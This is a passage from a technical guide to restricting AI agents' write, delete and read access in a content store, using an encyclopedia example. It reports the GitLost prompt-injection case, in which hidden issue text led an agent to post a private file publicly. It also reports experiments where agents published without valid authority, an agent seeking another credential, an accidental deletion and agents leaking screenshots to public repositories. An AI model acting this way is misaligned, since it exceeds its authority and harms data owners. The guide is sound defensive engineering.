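| Revoke all active sessions of the role | Everyone who took on the role before the revocation or within about 30 seconds after it | AWS describes it as immediate and allows about 30 seconds for the change to spread |

Blocking a single run by its session name requires a separate name for each run. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* notes that this name can change when a program switches roles. It is safer to block by "source identity", which the token service can set when it requests the credentials and which cannot change afterwards.

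The second method stops every batch that uses the role, and AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that users may lose unsaved work. The method also doesn't prevent anyone from getting new credentials, so the administrator must first stop the token service from issuing them for run 118. Otherwise, the runtime will obtain a working set about half a minute later.

Even a fast withdrawal will often come too late for a token that covers one batch. At 20 changes a second, an attacker can change all 200 articles in the batch in ten seconds, before anyone could react. Stopping new tokens still protects the remaining batches. Withdrawal matters more for the publisher's token, which covers every article, and for sessions that last several hours.

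### The token service's own credential

A token service needs broader permissions than any token it issues. To issue credentials for any table in a bucket, Polaris needs a role that covers the whole bucket, including permission to delete. The Polaris server's own identity has permission only to take on such roles, but whoever controls the server can use everything those roles allow. Google's catalog likewise needs an account with access to every bucket it serves.

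Contentful's ten-minute tokens also depend on a longer-lived secret, the app's private key. Anyone who copies it can request new tokens until an administrator removes the matching public key. The annotator's runtime therefore shouldn't hold the private key. A separate token service can hold it and give the runtime only the ten-minute token.

In the encyclopedia, the most valuable secret is the key that signs the tokens. A thief who had it could create a token for any identity, including the publisher, with any scope and an expiry date years away. The store would accept the token because its signature would be valid.

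Short-lived tokens reduce the number of places that hold a long-lived secret, though they don't eliminate such secrets. Instead of protecting a permanent key in each of, say, 200 agents, an administrator can concentrate on protecting one token service that contains no model, reads no web pages and runs on a machine the agents can't log in to. Polaris's documentation recommends that its server get its AWS identity from the hosting platform, and describes permanent keys in the server's settings as suitable only for local development.

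The store can make a stolen signing key less useful by refusing any token with a lifetime over ten minutes, because the thief would then have to keep forging new ones. An administrator can detect forgeries by comparing the store's log with the token service's. A forged token's number will appear only in the store's log, unless the thief reuses a real number.

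## Staged changes and checks at the moment of saving

An agent can edit content without holding any credential that can change it. The agent records its proposed edits, and a separate program checks them and saves them under its own identity. An edit waiting for this check is a **staged change**. The encyclopedia already stages changes to live articles, because the generator can write only drafts and the publisher makes the changes to the live articles. But the generator still holds a token that can write to the drafts collection and, on Sanity, also delete drafts. If the encyclopedia staged changes to drafts too, the generator would need no write token.

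### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates proposing from saving

GitHub's Agentic Workflows service lets AI agents work on Git repositories hosted on GitHub. It entered public preview on 11 June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). It runs on GitHub Actions, which starts automated jobs when something happens in a repository. The user writes a text file with settings at the top and instructions in ordinary English below.

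Programs in an ordinary Actions run share the same access, so an agent could read a password meant for another program. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes a design that assumes the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't:

1. The agent starts in an isolated container with read-only access to the repository. The write credentials stay outside the container, as does the key for calling the AI model.
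2. To change something, the agent calls a tool such as `create_issue`. The tool adds the request to a file, and the repository stays as it was.
3. The agent finishes its work and exits.
4. A detection job scans the proposals. GitHub's *Threat Detection* lists what it looks for: prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code.
5. A separate job with write permission reads the file, checks each proposal and applies the ones that pass.

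The agent has exited by the time the write job rejects a change, so it can't look for another credential the way PocketOS's agent did. Even an agent fully controlled by an attacker can't change the repository directly, but it can still copy confidential information it has read into a proposed public comment.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets the order of the write job's checks. The job checks the format of each proposal, counts the proposals, cleans the text, removes links to unapproved sites and confirms that the agent may write to the repository it named. It then fills in references to items that did not exist when the agent wrote the proposal. It makes changes only after completing all of these steps.

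### Caps, labels and targets

The write job receives all of a run's proposed changes before any are applied, so it can enforce limits that many content platforms cannot express.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs* sets a separate per-run cap for each type of change. The defaults are low, at one new issue, one comment and five calls to add labels, though each call can add up to ten labels, so a run can still add 50. Under the specification, a run that exceeds its cap loses the whole batch. If the encyclopedia copied this rule with a cap of 50 drafts, a generator that proposed 51 would save none of them. This is inconvenient when the extra draft is legitimate. But a generator that suddenly proposes 150 has probably gone wrong, and its first 50 drafts are no more trustworthy than the rest. Because the cap applies to each run separately, 200 misled runs could still save 10,000 drafts.

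GitHub also lets an administrator list the labels an agent may add and those it may never add. The encyclopedia needs such a rule because its permission table lets the annotator create any annotation, including approvals, so an annotator on an ordinary labelling run could approve a draft. A write job could accept `biography` and `needs-newer-source` from that run and refuse `approved`.

The write job can also select which item to change. By default, when an agent requests an update to an issue, the job updates the issue that started the run and ignores any issue number the agent supplies. This avoids the problem with Hardy's compiler, because the text the model reads no longer determines where the change is written. The encyclopedia could do the same for a run that revises one article. For a batch of 200, the generator has to specify which article each draft belongs to, and the write job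 can only check that the article is in the batch.

GitHub's way of cleaning text would be harder for an encyclopedia to copy. GitHub replaces links to unapproved sites in titles, descriptions and comments with the word "redacted". An encyclopedia cites sources from all over the web, so the same rule would remove most of the citations from its drafts.

### The generator without a write token

On GitHub, an agent proposes edits to files through a pull request, a set of changes that people can read and discuss before someone merges it into the main version. If the encyclopedia kept its articles as files in a Git repository, the generator's settings might be:

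```
permissions:
  contents: read

safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    max: 50
    max-patch-files: 1
    draft: true
```

The generator can read the repository and propose up to 50 pull requests per run. Each can change only one file, so an editor can accept one article's revision and reject another's. GitHub marks each pull request as a draft, and according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* the agent cannot override that setting. By default, the write job also blocks changes to the files that hold instructions for agents. Otherwise a misled generator could change how every later run behaves.

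With any other content store, the encyclopedia needs a small program of its own, which might be called the draft saver. It takes over the generator's permission to write drafts:

| Program | Credential | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Read only | Reads articles and proposes revisions |
| Draft saver | Writes drafts | Checks the batch list, the cap and the format, then saves |
| Editor, or annotator on a checking run | Writes annotations | Approves or rejects a particular version of a draft |
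| Publisher | Publishes | Makes an approved draft live |

The draft saver needs its own identity because the publisher must not be able to write drafts. The draft saver resembles the small service between the agent and the store, but that service handles requests one at a time while the agent runs. The draft saver waits until the generator has exited, so it can check the run as a whole.

An administrator can test the settings before letting the write job make real changes. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a preview in which the agent runs as usual but GitHub lists the changes instead of making them.

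### Publishing without a person

A staged change can still go live without a person looking at it. Some GitHub configurations publish text or merge pull requests automatically once the checks pass, although GitHub labels the merging feature experimental. An agent's review of a pull request can also count as an approval unless the administrator limits the agent to commenting or requesting changes. In the encyclopedia, this would let the annotator approve the generator's work even though no one had decided to allow it.

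Requesting a review does not ensure that it happens. GitHub warns that a successful request doesn't prove that the repository's rules require human approval. To require a person's approval, an administrator can put the write job in a protected environment with required reviewers. The job can't access its credentials until one of them approves.

Staged changes can also be old by the time someone applies them. If a write job fails or the detection job blocks the proposals, an administrator or maintainer can replay the run's saved proposals later. GitHub then applies them as if the original run had succeeded. By then, someone may have edited the article or changed their mind about the draft.

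### Why a version check is not enough

A version check is the usual protection against changes based on an old version. The publisher reads the Suez Canal article at version 7 and sends its revision on the condition that the article is still at version 7. If Maria has since saved version 8, the store refuses the revision, which would have overwritten her work. On the web, a program can state this condition in the `If-Match` request header.

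GitHub is more permissive. If the main version has changed since the agent started, the write job tries to merge both sets of edits. If the edits overlap, it leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. A merge without conflicts can still be wrong. If Maria corrects the canal's length in a table and the generator repeats the old length in the introduction, the edits don't overlap, but the article now contradicts itself.

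A version check also misses changes that happen outside the article:

1. At 14:00 Maria approves a draft based on version 7.
2. At 14:10 the publisher lists the approved drafts, including this one.
3. At 14:20 Maria learns that a journal has retracted the draft's main source, and she withdraws her approval.
4. At 14:30 the publisher reaches the draft and asks the store to publish it if the article is still at version 7.

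The article is still at version 7, so the store publishes the draft. The approval is a separate record that the version check does not read.

### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a stricter rule called commit-time authorization. "Commit" here means the moment when a change becomes permanent. At that moment, the store must have a complete and current justification for the exact change it is about to make. The justification has up to five kinds of evidence:

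| Evidence | What it establishes | For the Suez Canal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to approve the change has done so, and the approval is still in force | Maria's approval, not withdrawn |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The live article is still at version 7 |
| Dependency | Earlier steps have finished | The source checker has reported |
| Binding | The request matches what the person approved | Same article, same action, same text |
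| Eligibility | The route to the change is still open | Nobody has cancelled the run |

Every change needs a grant and a binding. The organisation decides which of the other three apply.

All the evidence must also belong to the same approval. In Santos-Grueiro's example, approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Nobody revokes approval 3.

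| | In force? | For the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No: it covers version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No: revoked | Yes: it covers version 8 |
| Approval 3's grant with approval 4's version | Yes | Yes |

A program that checks separately for an approval in force and for an approval of the current version can pass both checks using two different approvals, even though neither permits the change. In the encyclopedia, Maria might approve a draft against version 7 of an article. Her colleague Tom then adds a paragraph to the article, which creates version 8. He approves the draft against version 8, then withdraws his approval because the draft would delete his paragraph. Maria's approval is still in force and Tom's was for the current version, so the program would publish the draft and delete Tom's paragraph.

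The difference lies in the order of two conditions:

- **Mixed evidence passes:** for every kind of evidence, some approval supplies it.
- **Mixed evidence fails:** some approval supplies every kind of evidence.

Commit-time authorization uses the second condition and enforces it by requiring each piece of evidence to name its approval, so "the ticket is at version 8" becomes "the ticket is at version 8, for approval 4". The computer-checked proofs of this property assume that every approval has a unique identifier and that the services supplying the evidence are honest.

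One complete approval is enough, even if others have lapsed. If Maria and Tom both approve the same draft against version 8 and Maria then withdraws her approval, Tom's approval still permits publication. The encyclopedia may not want that when Maria has a serious objection. To prevent this, it would have to add "no editor has rejected this draft" to the list of premises, because the rule checks only the facts on that list.

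### Checking and saving in one step

Even if a publisher checks Maria's approval immediately before saving, she could withdraw it between the check and the save. The store has to check the approval and save the article in a single operation that nothing can interrupt. This is fairly easy if the approvals and the articles are in the same database, which can lock both records during the write.

If a separate service holds the approvals, it can issue a reservation, which permits one exact change, works once and expires soon. The store uses up the reservation as it saves the change. Maria cannot recall a reservation in this design, so if she withdraws her approval, the withdrawal may not take effect until the reservation expires. With a one-second reservation, the store might publish the draft up to a second after she withdraws her approval, or slightly later if the two computers' clocks disagree.

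A very short reservation may expire before the store can use it. In Santos-Grueiro's tests on cloud servers, with 16 programs changing different documents at once, about 96% of changes finished within 100 milliseconds and at least 99.69% within 300. When all 16 tried to change the same document, only one succeeded each time. A longer reservation would not have helped the other 15, because the successful change created a new version of the document and made their approvals outdated.

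### What the experiments found

Approvals fail in this way in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, which are notices describing a flaw and the version that fixes it, for three AI agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code). In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover. For example, one product showed the user a command but left out some of its arguments. In the other five, an approval remained in force after the facts it depended on changed, such as when someone rewrote a script after the user had approved it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. None of the 17 involves mixed approvals, which appear only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed.

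One experiment used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to fix two old bugs and publish the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each did both tasks twice per condition. In one condition, the agent read that it had permission to publish to production, and the release service then withdrew that permission without telling the agent.

| Check at publication | Runs | Published to production without permission |
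|---|---|---|
| Version only | 12 | 12 |
| Version and current approval | 12 | 0 |

This result follows from the design, because a service that never checks approvals cannot detect that one is gone. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In 11 of the 12 protected runs, the agent published instead to a staging site, which it had separate permission to use and which its instructions named as the fallback. In the other run, it stopped. The check also allowed all 12 publications that still had permission. All the code passed its tests, including the code in the 12 unauthorised releases, so the tests would not have revealed the problem.

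Another experiment examined whether agents could follow the rule themselves. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Each model did 18 tasks with two different changes of circumstance, for 36 runs per condition. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task without valid authority:

| Model | No signal | Told of the change | Could check the status |
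|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filter refused some of its requests. The "no signal" column is partly unfair to the agents, because their tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. Even among those 14, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 8 and Sonnet in 9.

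Telling the agent about a withdrawal therefore helps a great deal, and the encyclopedia should do it. Giving the agent a way to check helps only if the agent uses it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet did in 12. But a withdrawal can also come after the agent's last check, and only the store can detect that.

The extra check adds little time. Santos-Grueiro compared CommitGate, the program that selects a complete justification, with a simpler program that received the same evidence. CommitGate typically added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the decision to admit a change. The whole process, from that decision to the saved change, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. If the encyclopedia publishes 6,000 drafts in a full pass, the check adds less than four seconds, and the whole process takes about six minutes.

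Harmless changes can cancel a strict approval. In one test, the models requested two edits to the same ticket together, and a person approved both against version 7. The first edit created version 8, so the protected service refused the second. The encyclopedia therefore has another reason to save an article's text and its sources in one change. It could also tie an approval to the passages a draft replaces, so that a corrected comma elsewhere in the article doesn't send the draft back to Maria.

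### Delays and dependent steps

The results of a staged change don't exist until the agent has exited. SSW, a software consultancy, gives the example of an agent that looks for outdated documentation, opens an issue for each problem, and then proposes fixes that link to those issues. It can't do all of this in one run, because the issues have no numbers until the run ends. SSW recommends splitting the work into two workflows, with the first starting the second.

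GitHub has since removed part of this limitation. An agent can now use a temporary identifier for something it has asked GitHub to create, and the write job later replaces that identifier with the real one. The agent can also make one proposal wait until another has succeeded. This would let the encyclopedia's generator propose a new article on the Suez Canal Authority and link to it from the canal's article in the same run, but the generator still couldn't read the saved article and decide what to do next. If a later step fails, GitHub does not undo the earlier ones, so the new article could exist with nothing linking to it.

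### Human approval of drafts

Microsoft's ten-person Aspire team, which makes tools for software developers, has published figures on how long human approval takes. The team uses GitHub Agentic Workflows to keep its documentation up to date. Whenever the team merges a product change, an agent decides whether the documentation needs a new passage and, if so, drafts one. The engineer who reviewed the product change is then asked to review the draft, and the agent can never merge it.

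GitHub reports that the agent ran 396 times between 3 May and 2 June 2026 and produced 82 drafts. The team merged all of them, 38% within a day of the product change, half within 44.8 hours and 96% within a week. This was much faster than the team's old process, in which a writer might not notice a new feature for weeks. Two days would still be a long time for an encyclopedia to take to correct a false statement about a living person.

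GitHub takes the 100% merge rate as a sign that the agent chooses the right changes to document. Reviewers did reject some work from an earlier version, which drafted passages about internal changes that users would never see, and the team closed 9 of that version's 69 pull requests. But reviewers who approved everything out of habit would also produce a 100% merge rate. To tell these explanations apart, the team would need to know how often reviewers corrected drafts before merging them and how many errors readers found afterwards.

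Approving drafts out of habit is a greater risk for the encyclopedia because it has far more of them. Reviewing 6,000 drafts at five minutes each would take 500 hours, and an editor who has approved the last hundred without finding anything wrong will probably read the next one less carefully. GitHub's specification calls manual approval a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation, and relies on caps and automatic checks instead.

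Reserving human review for high-risk edits keeps the queue shorter. The editor should see the changed sentences next to the sources they cite, instead of a whole article and an "approve" button. To measure how carefully editors read, an administrator can occasionally add a draft with a known error to the queue and count how many editors catch it. The publisher must have a separate rule that blocks these drafts even if an editor approves them.

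None of the automatic checks can determine whether an edit is true. Suppose the generator changes the year the Suez Canal opened from 1869 to 1896, and Maria misses the error. Her approval is still valid, the article has not changed, the source checker has finished, and the text is exactly what she approved. The draft meets every condition of commit-time authorization, so the publisher posts it with the wrong year. GitHub's specification describes the same risk, that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review after publication.

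## Deletion, version history and recovery

An editor who later spots the wrong year in the Suez Canal article can correct it because the rest of the article is still there, but a deletion can remove the text needed for the repair. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which classifies agents' actions by whether anyone can undo them, gives deleting unique data without a backup as an example of an irreversible action, alongside a settled payment. With a backup, the same deletion is only a nuisance, so the harm depends largely on what the organisation set up beforehand.

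### Deletion by other names

Withholding the delete permission blocks only the requests that the store counts as deletions. Several other actions can destroy just as much:

| Action | What disappears | What brings it back |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting an article | The earlier text | Version history, if someone turned it on |
| Emptying a field | Its contents, such as the list of sources | Version history |
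| Unpublishing an article | The article, for readers only | Publishing it again |
| Force-pushing a Git branch | Saved changes that the new version of the branch leaves out | Another copy of the repository |
| Dropping a collection | Every document in it, perhaps with its history | A backup |

A branch is a series of saved changes in a Git repository. A force push replaces the server's copy of a branch with the sender's copy.

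A billing change can also delete old revisions. Sanity keeps them for 3 days on its free plan, 90 on Growth and 365 on Enterprise. According to Sanity's *History experience*, moving to a cheaper plan cuts the history of every document to the new limit. An encyclopedia that went from Enterprise to Growth would lose up to 275 days of revisions, and upgrading again would not restore them.

### No delete permission, delayed deletion and the trash

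The first protection is to give agents no delete permission, as in the encyclopedia's permission table. Its main drawback is some extra tidying for editors. An agent can still remove content by overwriting it, by finding a stronger credential, or through a platform rule such as Sanity's, under which update permission can include delete.

Some deletions are useful, though. The annotator might find two articles on the same battle. It can then file a deletion request as an annotation, and another identity carries out the request later:

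1. The annotator labels the duplicate `delete-requested` and gives its reason.
2. An editor approves the request.
3. Seven days later a small program, the remover, checks that the approval still stands and moves the article to the trash.

Anyone who controls the remover, or who can forge approvals or change their dates, can defeat this layer. The drawbacks are that readers see the duplicate for another week and somebody has to read the requests.

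The third layer, the trash, hides a document from readers but keeps it for a waiting period. Notion, a tool for shared documents, moves deleted pages and their contents to the trash, and the customer's retention settings determine what happens next. Anyone who can empty the trash or shorten the waiting period can defeat this layer, so the remover should have neither permission. The drawback of this layer is that the organisation pays to store unwanted documents a little longer.

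### Version history

A trash folder doesn't help with an overwritten article, which was never in it. For that, the store has to keep earlier versions.

Amazon's object storage, S3, does not do this by default. AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* describes what changes once an administrator turns versioning on:

- **Overwriting** an object adds a new version and keeps the old one.
- **A plain delete** adds a "delete marker". Ordinary requests for the object then get error 404 (not found), but every earlier version remains.
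- **A delete that specifies a version ID** removes that version permanently and leaves no marker.

If the generator and Maria save the same file at the same time, S3 keeps both versions, according to AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning*.

An agent may therefore overwrite files fairly safely, provided it has no permission to delete versions by ID or to suspend versioning. People with those permissions can still make files unrecoverable. An administrator can make this harder with "MFA delete", which requires a second form of authentication for both actions.

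S3 stores each version as a complete copy and charges for it. If an article takes 50 kilobytes, the 6,000 revisions in a full pass add 300 megabytes, which is very little, though video would take much more. Changing an object's tags does not create a new version, so an annotator that stored its labels as tags would leave no history of them.

Sanity keeps a document's history after the document is deleted, but its *Data retention policy* describes a "purge" request that permanently removes a document and all its revisions. When an administrator uses the generator's role to attempt forbidden actions in the test project, purging should be one of them.

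Git keeps a history, so an ordinary change that empties a file is easy to reverse, but a force push can overwrite that history. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a protection rule blocks force pushes to the branches it covers and prevents anyone from deleting them. By default, however, the rule does not apply to the repository's administrators, so a coding agent that runs under an administrator's account can still rewrite a protected branch's history. The setting "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" applies the rule to administrators too, although an administrator can presumably switch it off again. The setting also makes it less convenient for people to rewrite history when they have a good reason, and branch protection in private repositories requires a paid plan.

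### Retention locks

A retention lock stops people as well as agents from deleting a stored version before a set date. S3's version of it, Object Lock, works only with versioning turned on. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes three types:

| Lock | Who can remove it early |
|---|---|
| Governance mode | Anyone with a special bypass permission |
| Compliance mode | Nobody, not even the account's root user |
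| Legal hold, which has no end date | Anyone with permission to place or remove holds |

Governance mode is weaker in practice than it looks, because Amazon's web console automatically adds the request header needed to bypass the lock, which other programs have to add themselves. An administrator with the bypass permission can therefore delete a locked version in the console just by clicking "delete". In compliance mode, the only way to delete a locked version early is to delete the whole AWS account.

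The lock preserves a version but does not ensure that readers still see it. A misled agent can still save an empty article over a locked one or hide it behind a delete marker. AWS returns a success code for a delete request that omits the version ID, so a tester who checks only the code could conclude that the lock had failed. The test should instead try to delete a particular version by its ID, which AWS must refuse with error 403.

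Locks have drawbacks besides the cost of storage. In compliance mode, nobody can remove a mistake until the retention date passes. Anyone with permission to set a retention period can also extend one, and a hijacked agent could use that permission to lock thousands of junk files for years, so agents should not have it. A rule on the bucket can also set a maximum period. S3 blocks changes to its built-in annotations on a locked object, which is another reason to keep the annotator's labels in separate documents.

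### Backups under a separate account

All the layers so far depend on one account with one provider. If someone deletes that account, the versions and locks are lost too. The last layer is a copy in a second account, with different administrators and no logins shared with the first.

It is safer for a program in the backup account to fetch content with a read-only token than for the content store to send its backups out. Sending them requires a credential that can write to the backup account, and a thief could use that credential to overwrite the copies. Whoever controls the backup account can still destroy the copies, and backups made before an error can expire before anyone notices it.

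Recent losses support keeping a copy elsewhere. PocketOS recovered its database from disaster backups that Railway kept at another site. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus after William Baude of the University of Chicago asked it to renumber some pages. The files were later recovered from Dropbox.

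A backup is useful only if it can be restored. In 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*. A newspaper blamed an AI agent, but *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's own investigation found that a person had made the mistake, and that its programme director said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, but the series had to be edited again and its launch slipped into 2027. An organisation can find a broken backup earlier by restoring one to an empty test project every few months. The main burdens of this layer are running these rehearsals and paying for a second set of storage.

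### A faulty run that overwrites 200 articles

Suppose the generator is shortening every article's introduction, and an administrator has lifted the usual cap of 50 drafts per run for this job. Run 131 drops the last section from each of the 200 articles in its batch. The annotator, which was told to check introductions, approves the drafts, and the publisher makes them live between 10:00 and 10:10.

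By the time a reader complains at 15:00, the publisher has also posted 600 good revisions from other runs, and human editors have changed 12 of the damaged articles and 90 others.

Restoring the whole store to its state at 9:59 would repair all 200 articles but discard the 600 sound revisions and the editors' work on 102 articles. Sanity also has no built-in option for this. Editors restore documents one at a time, according to an AI-written answer in Sanity's *How to restore entire dataset to previous date or undo recent changes?* Whole-store recovery makes sense when nearly everything is damaged or when no history is left to work from, as with a deleted dataset.

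The alternative is to reverse only the changes run 131 made. A recovery program compares three versions of each article: the one before the run, the one the run produced and the current one.

| What happened after the run | Articles | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the article | 188 | Put back the version from before the run |
| An editor changed a passage the run had left alone | 9 | Put back the earlier version, then reapply the edit |
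| An editor changed the same passage, for example by rewriting the lost section | 3 | An editor chooses |

Editors may still be working during the repair, so the program should save each article only if it hasn't changed since the comparison, and compare again if it has. It should also add the old text as a new version instead of erasing later versions. *Revision history*, the manual for the shared-document tool Outline, describes restoring this way. Investigators can then still see the faulty text, and a mistaken repair can be undone.

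Finding the 200 changes can take longer than reversing them. Sanity's *Find and restore deleted documents* shows how to list a dataset's recent changes and filter them by author and time, but the publisher is the author of all 800 revisions, so filtering by author would not help. At two minutes per revision, an editor would need almost 27 hours to inspect them all. The list of articles in batch 131 would shorten the search, but only once somebody knew which run was at fault.

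If the publisher had logged the run number with every change, the editor could look up one damaged article, see "run 131" and find the other 199 in seconds. Resolving the three conflicts might then take half an hour. Nobody can reliably add run numbers afterwards. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, also argues, more generally, that a system has to record whatever it will need to reverse an action when it takes that action. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

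Other work may have built on the faulty text. For example, the annotator might have labelled some of the damaged articles "too short" between 10:10 and 15:00. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a method for a similar problem, in which an agent has acted on false entries in its own memory. The method traces everything that followed from them, keeps whatever has independent support and redoes the rest. The encyclopedia could do this for labels if each one recorded the version of the article that the annotator had read. The encyclopedia could not recall copies that other websites had already made.

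The recovery program needs permission to change live articles, so its token is as dangerous as the publisher's. An administrator should start the program by hand, with a token that covers only those 200 articles and expires within an hour.

### Erasing personal data for good

Every layer above makes content harder to destroy, but the law sometimes requires an organisation to destroy it. If the generator copies a private person's phone number from a web page into an article, editing the number out is not enough, because it remains in the old version.

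Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that organisations erase their personal data. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, lists six grounds for erasure. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data or may have processed it unlawfully. There are also five exceptions, including freedom of expression and archiving in the public interest. An encyclopedia could often rely on these exceptions to keep a politician's biography, but probably not to keep the politician's phone number.

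Organisations struggle to delete personal data from backups. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) report draws on replies from 764 organisations, and half of the responding authorities raised concerns about personal data in backups. Many organisations had no specific procedure and waited for old backups to expire. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup isn't always advisable. In that case, it says, the organisation should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. The law requires erasure "without undue delay", and the EDPB acknowledges that it may need to explain what this means for backups.

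A long compliance lock is therefore a poor fit for content that may include personal data, because nobody could carry out a valid deletion request until the lock expired. The encyclopedia could use governance mode, or a 30-day compliance lock, which leaves time to notice a faulty run. A lawyer should review the lock period, because neither choice settles the legal question.

Some identity must still have the power to erase for good. In the encyclopedia it belongs to a separate program, the eraser, which contains no model and takes no requests from agents:

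1. The person responsible for data protection opens a case and lists the exact documents and versions.
2. A second person confirms the list.
3. The token service issues a token for that case alone, valid for ten minutes.
4. The eraser removes the listed versions and logs the case number, the document IDs and both people's names, but not the erased text.
5. The backup account receives the same list and applies it again after any restore, before readers can see the restored content.

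A cap of, say, five documents a day would limit the damage if someone took over the eraser. An administrator would have to raise the cap for a larger case.

The eraser's task depends on the store. On S3, it must delete each affected version by its ID, because a delete marker would leave them all in place. If the versions have governance locks, it also needs the bypass permission. On Sanity, a purge removes the whole document, so an editor has to recreate the article without the phone number, and the article's history is lost. Sanity keeps document IDs until someone deletes the entire dataset, so an ID should never contain a person's name. In Git, removing text from old versions means rewriting the history and force-pushing it. GitHub lets an administrator limit force-pushing to specific people or teams. Copies that others have already downloaded will still contain the number.

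## What an agent can read, including stored credentials

An agent with read-only access to a confidential note can still leak it by copying it somewhere public. Once strangers have read the note, the leak can't be undone, whereas version history can restore a deleted article.

Anyone may read the encyclopedia's published articles, but its drafts and annotations can be confidential. Suppose the subject of a biography complains through a lawyer, and Maria records the complaint and the subject's home address in an annotation. The generator reads annotations to find what needs revising, and it also reads web pages written by strangers. A hidden instruction on one of those pages could lead it to put the address in a draft. If the annotator approves the draft, the publisher makes it live.

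Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The generator can send data out without publishing a draft. When it fetches a web page, it sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and that address can include private data.

### GitLost

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, demonstrated such a leak in GitHub Agentic Workflows, the service in which an agent proposes changes and a separate job applies them. Levi published the findings in *GitLost* on 6 July 2026. The workflow Noma tested started whenever someone assigned an issue (a request or problem report in a repository) to a person. The agent read the issue's title and text and could post a comment on it. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

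Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes a test in which Noma posted an issue with hidden instructions in a public repository. The GitHub agent followed them, read a file in a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. GitHub's guardrails against this failed. An attacker would have needed no password or programming skill, only the ability to open an issue. No organisation lost data in the test, because Noma used its own repositories.

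The agent stayed within its permissions throughout, and nobody stole a credential. Keeping the write credentials away from the agent made no difference, because comments were among the changes the workflow allowed.

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub had not added a warning, proposed by Noma, to its documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The article described the flaw as having no fix in code. That is true of prompt injection in general, but an administrator can remove the access that made this leak possible. According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a workflow cannot read other repositories by default. Someone has to give it a personal access token that covers them. GitHub also states that one layer of its design does not protect against permissions set wrongly in the settings.

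GitHub has protections against moving private content to public places. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change of 12 July, lets an administrator switch them off entirely or for particular tool servers. The service's strict mode rejects switching them off entirely. The change doesn't mention GitLost, so it is not evidence that GitHub was responding to Noma.

GitHub Agentic Workflows was fully released on 28 October (Rojas, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, 2026). According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the default protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so an organisation still has to check each workflow's settings.

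### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can leak private content even if nobody has tried to mislead it. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that developers had asked their agents to show how a page looked before and after a change. GitHub's command-line program could not attach a picture to a proposed change, so the agents created new public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them.

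Glow, the security company that found the images, traced 93% of cases to repositories under employees' personal usernames, which a company's own checks would not cover. The agents could read private content and publish it, and they needed no malicious instruction to do so. Denying them permission to create public repositories would have blocked this route.

Microsoft (2026) recommends a "Rule of Two" for agents in automated workflows, under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching sensitive systems or secrets, and changing something or communicating with the outside. The encyclopedia's generator has to read web pages and save drafts, so under this rule it must not be able to read anything sensitive. The screenshot leak suggests that agents that can publish directly need even stricter limits.

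### Ways to limit reading

The encyclopedia can restrict reading in several ways, and most content platforms support at least one of them:

| Limit | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Complaints go in a collection that no agent can read | An editor may file a complaint in the wrong place |
| Document filter | An agent reads only articles marked "published" | A wrong mark exposes or hides an article |
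| Field | An agent reads a note but not the contact details in it | Some platforms, such as Hygraph, cannot restrict single fields |
| Batch | An agent reads only its 200 articles | The agent cannot see related articles elsewhere |

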